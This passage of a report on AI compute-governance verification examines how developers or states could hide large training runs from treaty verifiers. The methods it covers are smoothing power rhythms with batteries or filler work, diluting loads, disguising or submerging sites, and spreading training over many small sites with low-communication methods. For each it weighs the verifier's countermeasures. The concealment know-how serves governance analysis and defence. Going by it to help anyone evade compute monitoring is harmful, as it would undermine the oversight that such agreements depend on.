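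The program slowed training by less than 3%, and Meta reports that it completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power. But Meta's monitoring system reads its power equipment only every one to three seconds. If the result comes from that system, it could have missed a remaining one-second ripple. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, filling the dips did not hide any training from the tracker. Settling the question would require a fast meter on a real cluster.

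NVIDIA's GB200 can also do this in hardware, by keeping each chip's power above a floor of up to 90% of its rated maximum. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated maximum. For a 100 MW job, that is a swing of at least 20 MW, which is too much for a utility that allows only 10 MW.

Both methods waste energy. The 100 MW run that drops to 70 MW for 0.3 seconds of every second averages 91 MW. Filling its dips completely would raise that average to 100 MW, an increase of about 10%. Choukse and colleagues found an increase of 10.5% when they simulated the 90% floor on a real training trace. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that such dummy work costs a gigawatt site tens of millions of dollars a year.

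Filler work could also give a dishonest operator an excuse. If a verifier found that a site had used 10% more energy than its declared work required, the operator could say that the extra energy was used to smooth the site's power draw.

### Storing energy instead

An energy store charges when the chips pause and discharges when they work, so it wastes much less energy. It doesn't need to hold much energy. To flatten the 100 MW run, it would supply 9 MW for 0.7 seconds and take in 21 MW for 0.3 seconds, which is 6.3 megajoules (about 1.75 kWh) per cycle. The hard part is handling so much power without wearing out over the 2.5 million one-second cycles in a 29-day run.

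*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that supercapacitors tolerate very frequent charging better than batteries do, but cannot supply power for minutes at a time. The batteries that data centres already keep for power cuts last only minutes and are not meant to smooth the load constantly, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

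Operators are already installing storage built to smooth their power draw. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in 2025 that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus site. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes capacitors inside the rack's power supplies that hold 65 joules per accelerator. In a test during language model training, the capacitors cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30% and removed most of the fast fluctuations. Santiago Grijalva, an engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that this was "a moderate big deal", but noted that it was limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

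The capacitors suit short dips best. For a chip that draws 1.2 kW, smoothing the 30% dip in the example would take about 76 joules, slightly more than the capacitors hold. An 80% dip would take about 200 joules, and a five-second cycle would need five times as much energy as a one-second cycle. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) claim only that the capacitors smooth changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds.

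Their own design adds a battery to each rack. In tests on a 10 kW prototype, the rack's power fell by 80% almost at once, while the power drawn from the grid changed over tens of seconds. The battery follows this rule:

d(i_B)/dt = −β × i_B − d(i_R)/dt

Here i_R is the current the rack uses, i_B is the current flowing into the battery, and β is the fastest change the grid allows, as a fraction of the rack's full power per second. When the rack's current drops suddenly, the battery's rises by the same amount and then fades slowly. For a rhythm with frequency *f*, the rule implies that the share of the swing still reaching the grid is

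β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

If β is 0.1, this leaves 1.6% of a one-second rhythm, 8% of a five-second one and 33% of a 22-second one. The 22-second figure matters because the largest dips in Choukse and colleagues' production trace were about that far apart. More of a slow rhythm would remain, but the tracker does not currently search for slow rhythms.

The cost would not deter a serious developer. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, puts the parts for a 10 kW prototype at $3,500. At the same price per kilowatt, the parts for 100 MW would cost $35 million, a small fraction of the cost of the accelerators. Installation and replacement batteries would cost extra.

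### How much smoothing would defeat the tracker?

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load. Their tracker compares the signal's strength at each frequency with its strength at the others in the same range, so a store that reduced them all by the same proportion would probably hardly change the score until the meter's own noise became important.

In their model, the background fluctuations of a training run have about 1,000 times the spectral power of the meter noise, which makes them about 30 times as large in megawatts. Energy storage would therefore have to shrink the swings by a factor of more than 30 to hide even these fluctuations in the meter noise. Hiding the run's rhythm, which stands out above the background, would take a larger reduction.

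Meeting a utility's limit takes much less smoothing than hiding the run. To satisfy Southern Company's 10 MW cap, the example run's operator would only have to cut its 30 MW swings to a third, which would probably leave the run detectable. The rack battery with β at 0.1 would shrink swings that repeat every second by a factor of 63, which might hide them. These estimates are rough because real equipment does not weaken all frequencies equally and the researchers chose the meter noise for illustration.

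### Where the verifier can put the meter

An energy store doesn't change the chips' own power use. Kimpson and colleagues therefore suggest placing a meter between the store and the chips, where the rhythm is still at full strength. A meter on the store itself would also work, because under the *EasyRider* rule almost all of a one-second swing flows in and out of the battery.

How easily a verifier can measure the data centre's load separately from the energy storage depends on where the storage is. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes putting it beside the data centre, connected at the same point on the grid. A verifier could clamp one meter on the cable to the storage and another on the cable to the data centre.

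But the industry is also moving storage into the racks. Choukse and colleagues favour this because it protects the wiring and equipment between the racks and the grid. A verifier would then need meters inside the racks, probably thousands at a large site, or a smaller set that it could move between racks without warning.

Filler work and power floors are harder to counter because they flatten the power draw of the chip itself, so the original rhythm is missing everywhere upstream. A fast probe might still help, because Meta's filler does arithmetic without using the chip's main memory, while the optimizer update that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe picked out uses memory heavily. Nobody has published a test of such a probe against filler work.

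### Mixing training with other work

Dilution means running enough other work alongside training that training no longer dominates the site's power use. A company that already serves many users can do this cheaply, and it weakens some measurements much more than others.

Mixed workloads weaken total load most as a signal. A verifier who sees a gigawatt site using a gigawatt learns almost nothing about a 100 MW training run inside it. Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting, a check that compares a site's power use with what its declared chips should draw. This might expose undeclared chips, but it would not reveal training on declared ones.

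The daily pattern is also easy to disguise. An operator could slow training at night so that the site's total power use rose and fell as if it were serving users. Cutting a run's power by a third for eight hours each night would reduce its computing by roughly 11%.

A dominant rhythm is harder to hide, because variations in unrelated loads partly cancel out. If a tenth of a site's 100,000 accelerators train one model, and each accelerator again varies by 200 W, the training load swings by 2 MW. If the other 90,000 answer users in independent groups of eight, their total load varies by only about 170 kW. If their loads instead have a correlation of 1%, as Google's data might suggest, the total varies by about 1.8 MW, nearly as much as the training load. The training rhythm could still stand out because it is concentrated around one frequency, but by a much smaller margin.

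Kimpson and colleagues tested dilution by mixing the run with other training rather than with inference. Each run took between 20% and 90% of the site's computing power. They did not test smaller shares, which matter at the largest sites, where a tenth of the power is enough for 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Meters on smaller parts of a site can help detect a hidden training run. Meta's data centre has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60. Each switchboard supplies roughly 2.5 MW of computing equipment. If a hidden run used a tenth of the chips and kept them together, it would fill six switchboards, and their meters would show almost nothing but training.

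The operator could respond by spreading the run evenly over all 60 switchboards. On the same assumptions as before, with unrelated inference groups, the training load on each switchboard would then vary only 1.4 times as much as the load from other work, compared with 11 times for the whole site. The verifier would need to add up the 60 readings to recover the stronger signal. Spreading the run might also slow it down, since Meta's scheduler places jobs to suit the network.

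Unrelated industrial equipment behind the same meter can also hide the load. An electric arc furnace, for example, would add large, irregular swings in power use. The simplest solution is a separate meter on the cable to the computers, if the verifier can inspect the wiring and confirm that it has found every cable.

### Generating power on site

A data centre with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records, but it still needs fuel. At 40% efficiency, a gas plant that supplies 130 MW burns about 780,000 cubic metres of gas a day and emits roughly 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Using diesel, the site would need about 26 large road tankers of fuel a day. A plant of this size would normally also need permits, although a government hiding its own project could keep them secret.

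An isolated site also has more trouble with power swings. *EasyRider* reports that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10–20 MW a minute. The example run's load changes by 30 MW in a fraction of a second. An operator who left the grid to avoid notice would therefore need more smoothing equipment.

A nuclear reactor avoids the constant fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts. The United States alone has at least 100 naval reactors of various sizes. Scher and Thiergart conclude that secretly generating hundreds of megawatts would be difficult but feasible for a state.

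The comparison shows that the power source could be compact, but not that a state could easily conceal the whole project. Few countries build naval reactors, and rivals watch them closely. The reactor also adds heat: if it turns a third of its heat into electricity, a 130 MW data centre and its reactor together release about 390 MW of heat, three times as much as the data centre alone. But better chips reduce the power required. By the earlier estimate, 10^26 FLOP on B200s takes 56 GWh, or 78 MW for 30 days.

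Wasil and colleagues point out that an operator could put the data centre inside a power plant, where fuel deliveries, heat and heavy cables look normal. A verifier could compare the fuel burned with the electricity the plant sends out. Power plants typically use several percent of their output to run their own equipment, so 130 MW missing from a 1,000 MW plant should stand out. A gap of 13 MW might not, and that would be enough power for 10,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 293 days.

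Wasil and colleagues suggest checking suspicious energy use against customs records of computing equipment. They acknowledge that this kind of energy monitoring is still unproven in practice.

### Distant observers and agreed meters

An observer without access to the site usually has hourly or monthly totals at best, which are too coarse to show the one-second rhythm. Smoothing therefore does little to help conceal an undeclared site, where the operator mainly needs to hide the total load and the heat. At a declared site, hiding the rhythm matters more than hiding the load, because the verifier already knows about the load and wants to know what it is for.

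| Masking method | Effect on a distant observer | Effect on an agreed meter at the site's supply | Verifier's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries or capacitors | Little | Can remove most of the rhythm | Meter the store, or the cable between it and the chips |
| Filler work or a power floor | Slightly higher total load | Weakens the rhythm, perhaps greatly | Sensors at the chips, not yet tested for this |
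| Other computing | Hides the run in a larger total | Weakens the rhythm less than the total | Meters on switchboards as well as the whole site |
| Other industry | Gives the load an innocent explanation | Can add irregular swings | A separate meter for the computers |
| On-site generation | Removes the load from utility records | None, if the verifier meters every supply | Inspect the wiring for other supplies |

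## Can an undeclared data centre be found by its electricity or heat?

An outside observer can probably find an undeclared data centre that draws 10 MW or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide it. Smaller sites are hard to tell from hospitals, supermarkets and offices. If a state tries to hide a site, even one with 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

### What an observer looks for

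The main clue in electricity records is a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A long training run fits this steady pattern better than a site that serves users, where load follows demand.

From above, the clues are the equipment around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its list of AI data centres, names three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

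- **Cooling equipment**, usually rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof
- **Backup generators**, usually a row of diesel units along the side of the building
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst needs images with pixels no more than 50 cm across to recognize these features, and finer ones to make out the small fans on some chillers. Truck bays along a building's edges suggest a warehouse rather than a data centre. Some clues may be hidden, because power cables can run underground and substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates are sometimes indoors.

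A site is easier to spot during construction than afterwards, when little changes on the outside. Images of Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, show fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer Khazna announced a data centre there. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

However, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images can reveal even very large data centres without prior clues to their location, because the buildings may look too much like others. A government could afford the images. At the report's lowest price of about $15 per square kilometre, one set covering an area the size of France would cost around $8 million, although sharper images can cost many times more. Deciding which buildings to examine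 more closely would be harder.

### How the search gets harder as sites shrink

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well an observer could find sites of different sizes. The last column of the table adds how long each site would take to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, using the same assumptions about H100s as before.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous load | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
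|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States alone | 293 days |

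At 10 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment looks too big for the building. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but cooling towers mostly serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a medium-sized office. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container and uses the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

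Electricity records produce many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so the number above 1 MW must lie between those two estimates. Pilz and Heim thought their estimate for sites above 10 MW was probably too low because their data lacked many Chinese and company-owned sites. Developers have built many more data centres since then.

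Cryptocurrency mines are particularly easy to confuse with AI sites because they also run racks of chips around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest can draw up to 500 MW.

Combining the two methods would narrow the search. A data centre disguised as a warehouse might still use far too much electricity for a warehouse, and one whose load resembles a factory's might have rooftop equipment that a factory wouldn't have.

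The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and the detection rate does not show how many ordinary buildings the program would mistake for data centres in a nationwide search. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

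The amount of computing that can run on less than 10 MW is also growing. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kW per H100-equivalent, counting the whole site. Further efficiency gains would let an operator fit more computing into an ordinary-looking building.

How much this matters depends on the compute limit. A site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a verifier enforcing that limit could largely ignore such a site. But the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the same site could exceed the lowest of these in a month.

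### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases. If it knows only the town or county, its researchers search satellite images for cleared land and familiar building designs. They found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing buildings there with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

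Once they have the location, the researchers count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each one can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate

computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and usually by 1.4 for others, gives the total power of the site.

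At a Google building in Omaha, for example, images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Permits provide a check, because backup generators usually need an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW for each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

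Images of cooling units do not show how fast the fans are turning, and Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with 15.1 GW of computing equipment, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the list favours sites in the United States and those that opened in 2024 or later, and it is missing many sites below 100 MW. But a verifier looking for a secret site would first have to identify all the ordinary sites that aren't on the list.

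The list is also weak evidence about sites that someone wants to hide, because most of the leads came from public information. The method also fails on some designs even when nobody is trying to hide the site. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

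Finding a site doesn't show whether it trains models either. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company uses a site, or how much of it that company uses. Finding an undeclared site would give a verifier a reason to ask for an inspection, but it wouldn't be evidence of a forbidden training run.

### What infrared images can show

An infrared camera can show whether equipment is running, which an ordinary photograph usually cannot. How well this works from orbit depends heavily on resolution. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating temperatures in cities, notes that the US government's Landsat satellite records surface temperature in pixels 100 metres across, once every 16 days. The 2,000-square-metre building in Koopmanschap and Barten's example would fill only a fifth of one pixel.

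HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 metres, so about 160 would cover the same building. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to pick out useful details. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes the satellite's first published images, which show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. HotSat-2 photographed the Cuban site, a refinery, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude.

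SatVu had already published a 3.5-metre infrared image of a large data centre at Rockdale, Texas, from an earlier satellite. SatVu (2025) reports that the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. Such an image would help a verifier check whether a supposedly closed site was still running. However, the Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, and an observer couldn't tell from its heat that it wasn't training AI models.

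Coarse measurements can also mislead. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite records to estimate that the land surface around AI data centres warms by 2°C on average after they start operating. If waste heat caused the warming, free satellite data might be enough to find large sites.

The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites mostly detected new roofs and paving. The study's pixels were at least 500 metres across, and sunlit buildings and roads can be 20°C warmer than grass. Replacing grass with buildings and roads across a tenth of a pixel could therefore raise its average temperature by 2°C, whether the site was a data centre or a supermarket.

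Masley also calculates that if all the heat from a 100 MW site reached the ground within 1.6 km, it would supply about 12.5 watts per square metre. The 1.5°C of surface warming that the study reports at that distance would take at least 15. Most of the heat rises or blows away, and Masley estimates the warming from waste heat at 0.02–0.05°C. He admits that his own explanation does not account for why the temperature jumps when a site starts operating instead of rising gradually during construction. But the energy calculation is strong evidence that waste heat is not the main cause of the reported warming.

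Sensors on the ground can detect the heat only from nearby. For Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four mostly air-cooled sites near Phoenix, with capacities from 36 to 169 MW. The cooling equipment blew out air 8–14°C warmer than its surroundings. Downwind, the air was on average only 0.7–0.9°C warmer than upwind, and the difference disappeared beyond about 500 metres. A verifier could use such sensors to check a suspicious building but not to search a region.

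### Cooling towers and water

The type of cooling affects how visible a data centre's heat is in an infrared image. An air-cooled chiller releases heat as warm air. A cooling tower evaporates water, so much of the heat leaves as vapour without making the air much hotter. On a hot, dry day, the air leaving the tower can even be cooler than the air around it. An infrared image may therefore lead analysts to underestimate the power use of a site with cooling towers.

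Evaporative cooling, however, can be detected by its water use. Removing 10 MW of heat entirely by evaporation takes roughly 350 tonnes of water a day, which has to come from a public supply, a well or a river.

Discharging the heat into a large body of water hides it better. A 150 MW site would warm a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres a second by only about 0.04°C after mixing, so an infrared camera would have to detect the warmer patch near the outlet.

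An operator could go further and put the whole data centre underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that infrared sensors would probably miss such a site unless the water was shallow and calm. They think power and cooling would be manageable even for 100,000 H100s, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 30 minutes, and many common repairs require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand.

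A state could install many spare chips and connections, but construction would attract attention. Laying undersea power cables requires specialized ships, and perhaps only 20 to 30 in the world are suitable. These are commercial vessels, so they carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to cheat with an underground site or one disguised as another industry.

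### Infrared images of xAI's turbines

The clearest published cases involve gas turbines, not computers. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, commissioned a flight over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Gas Outlook reports that infrared images showed 33 of 35 turbines giving off heat. xAI had applied for permits for only 15.

In January 2026 Evan Simon, a reporter for the news organization Floodlight, flew an infrared drone near the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. Fences and trees hid most of the plant from the street, so he launched the drone from a neighbour's garden. Three experts examined the images before Floodlight reported that at least 15 turbines were running, Simon told Gillies in *Inside the reporting*. Emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators confirmed that the site had 27 turbines without permits.

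Turbines are easier to detect than chips because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air. An operator who generates power on site to stay out of utility records may therefore create a stronger heat signal, although that signal would show only that the site was producing electricity.

The locations of both sites were already public, and the images showed only how many machines were running. An observer may not get as close to a site in another country. Satellites can pass over without permission, but a state can keep aircraft and drones out of its airspace.

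### If a state tries to hide the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an observer could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The range is their judgement rather than a measured limit, and they say that active concealment needs more research. Even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under a year.

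Other physical traces would be of limited help. Vibration sensors might detect fans and compressors in an underground site, but they have to be close to it, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. Intercepting network traffic would reveal little, because the chips exchange training data over cables inside the building.

Workers may be more likely than heat to reveal an undeclared data centre. Epoch AI reports that about 3,000 workers were on site at Abilene in July 2025, and that a project of that size takes around two years to build. Any worker on a secret project of that size could disclose it. A 10 MW site would need far fewer workers and leave fewer documents.

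The number of chips in the world also limits the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

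The bound is loose. A million H100s would have about as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, the largest site on Epoch AI's list by that measure, and a secret cluster of 100,000 would need only a tenth of them. The bound also assumes that chips with a known owner are at declared sites. A company could buy chips openly and install some in an undeclared building, so a verifier would also have to count the chips at every declared site.

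## Does spreading training across sites defeat detection?

Spreading a training run across many sites makes each site harder to find, but it does not reduce the total electricity the run needs. A run of 10^26 FLOP that draws 130 MW in one place could instead use thirteen 10 MW sites, each about the smallest an outside observer can reliably find. Newer training methods let such sites work together over ordinary business internet connections. However, the largest run published by May 2026 that used these methods took about 200 times less computing than 10^26 FLOP.

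### Why developers keep the chips together

In ordinary training, the chips exchange gradients at every step, with one value for each parameter, so larger models have more data to exchange. Inside a data centre, connections of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more carry this traffic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that a single location lets staff maintain all the hardware in one place.

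Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Each step processes 63 million tokens, the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one step needs

6 × 400 billion × 63 million ≈ 1.5×10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s finish a step in 3.8 seconds, and the whole run takes about 660,000 steps.

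Now divide the chips among thirteen sites. At two bytes per value, the gradients come to 800 gigabytes. In the usual method of adding them up, each of *n* sites sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times that amount, which is 1.48 terabytes for thirteen sites. The speed of the links then depends on how often the sites synchronize:

- **At every step**, each site sends 1.48 terabytes every 3.8 seconds, or about 3,100 Gbps. If the exchange may take up only 5% of the step, the links have to be 20 times faster still.
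- **Every 500 steps**, each site sends the same amount every 32 minutes, or 6.2 Gbps on average. Using four bits per value instead of sixteen cuts this to about 1.6 Gbps.

Over the whole run, each site would send about 980 petabytes if it synchronized at every step, but only 2 petabytes if it synchronized every 500 steps. Home connections are far too slow for the ordinary method of synchronizing at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over 60-megabit links would take 5,000 years.

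### Dedicated fibre between large sites

A rich company can buy faster links between sites. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. In a test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two distant data centres at over 96% of the efficiency of a single site, although signals took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

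Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network would connect the sites. Training a model with 72 trillion parameters would require links of 6 million Gbps between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

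Companies would build such a network to get enough power, and it would hide very little. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw more than twice as much power as the whole 10^26 FLOP run in the example, and laying the cable would require permits in many places. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power for them, because more links mean more failures and more complicated engineering.

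### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data. Chips within a site still combine their gradients at every step.
2. After a set number of steps, each site calculates how far its parameters have moved.
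3. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
4. Every site loads the updated model and starts again.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θ_m for those that site *m* ends up with, the average change across M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the sites don't need to stop for a long exchange, but they still have to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, and the others catch up later.

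*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google's announcement of the work, reports that in simulations with eight data centres, this method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth where ordinary training needed 198 Gbps. Google also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization over the same links. The researchers admit this comparison is somewhat contrived, since a company planning to synchronize at every step would install more bandwidth first.

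Research on these methods continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for example, reduces the time sites spend waiting by letting their copies of the model match only approximately, but its largest test used a model with about a billion parameters.

It is unclear how much computing these methods waste. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training. In earlier DiLoCo experiments, which Epoch AI cites, going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the amount of computing by 1.5. If that penalty kept growing at the same rate, thirteen sites would need about 1.65 times as much computing as one site to produce an equally good model. Rahman expects the penalty to shrink as models get larger.

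The largest published training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, and used 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

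Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training networks will catch up with the largest training runs this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found performed 9×10^17 useful FLOP per second, equivalent to about 2,300 H100s drawing 3 MW. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years.

That obstacle matters less for a verifier worried about a government or a large company, which could use chips it already owns. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" only for runs in which one central body coordinates distant groups of chips, and treats decentralised training as a separate case.

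### Thirteen sites of 10 MW

The table applies these figures to the 10^26 FLOP run. Each of the thirteen sites has about 7,700 H100s.

| | One site | Thirteen sites, synchronizing at every step | Thirteen sites, synchronizing every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load per site | 130 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Time to train an equally good model | 29 days | about 30 days | 29–48 days |
| Total energy | 91 GWh | 91–95 GWh | 91–150 GWh |
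| Traffic sent by each site | none | at least 3,100 Gbps | about 6 Gbps |
| Combined power swing, if each site dips by 30% | 39 MW | 39 MW | about 11 MW |

Total energy therefore stays the same or rises. That helps a verifier only if it knows that all thirteen sites are part of the same training run and can add up their electricity use.

Spreading the run gives an observer more chances to find part of it. If the observer had an independent 20% chance of finding each of the thirteen sites, the chance of finding at least one would be 95%. At 5% per site, it would be 49%. But the chances would probably not be independent, because an operator could use one good disguise for every building. Finding one 10 MW site is also weak evidence of a 10^26 FLOP run, since that site alone would need more than a year to complete it.

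Registration rules could make it illegal to hide such sites, even if they were hard to find. Each site could perform about 7.6×10^18 operations a second at peak, far below the 10^20 threshold in President Biden's executive order. The Commerce Department's proposed rule counted only chips connected at more than 300 Gbps, so the thirteen sites, linked at 6 Gbps, would not have counted as a single cluster. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are much stricter. One would license or monitor sites above 10^18 operations a second, another above 10^17, and a third above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Each of the thirteen sites would exceed all three limits.

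### What happens to the rhythm

A meter at one of the thirteen sites should still show the regular power swings of training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe each group of chips in their system as a smaller version of an ordinary training job, so the chips at a site would still pause together. Power use at a 10 MW site would swing by about 3 MW. This is an inference from how the software works, and confirming it would require measurements of real sites.

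However, the rhythm may be too slow for the tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed. A step of 3.8 seconds corresponds to 0.26 Hz, just below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz, and the steps in Epoch AI's 10 GW plan would last almost five seconds. The steps are this long because of the large batch rather than the number of sites.

Synchronizing at every step creates another clue, because power use at all thirteen sites would dip at nearly the same moment. If a verifier had accurately timed meters at several declared sites, a shared rhythm would be strong evidence that the sites were training one model. A serious fault at one site would also stall the rest. Low-communication training removes most of this link between sites. In the decoupled version, the sites run at their own speeds and keep going when one fails.

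Early low-communication runs alternated slowly between computing and synchronizing. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the contributors' machines computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven. If the chips were mostly idle while synchronizing, even a meter read every few minutes could have recorded the 45-minute cycle. Newer methods exchange data while the chips keep computing, which would make that cycle fade or disappear.

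Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites, because many machines can generate answers without exchanging gradients. A later project, INTELLECT-2, did this with more than 800 machines, and those generating answers did four times as much computing as those updating the model. The power use of a site that only generated answers would look like that of an inference site.

### Network traffic as a signal

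Traffic between sites may be a better clue than power because it could reveal which sites are working together. Links of thousands of gigabits per second require special equipment and many fibres, which are hard to explain at a site that supposedly just answers users' questions.

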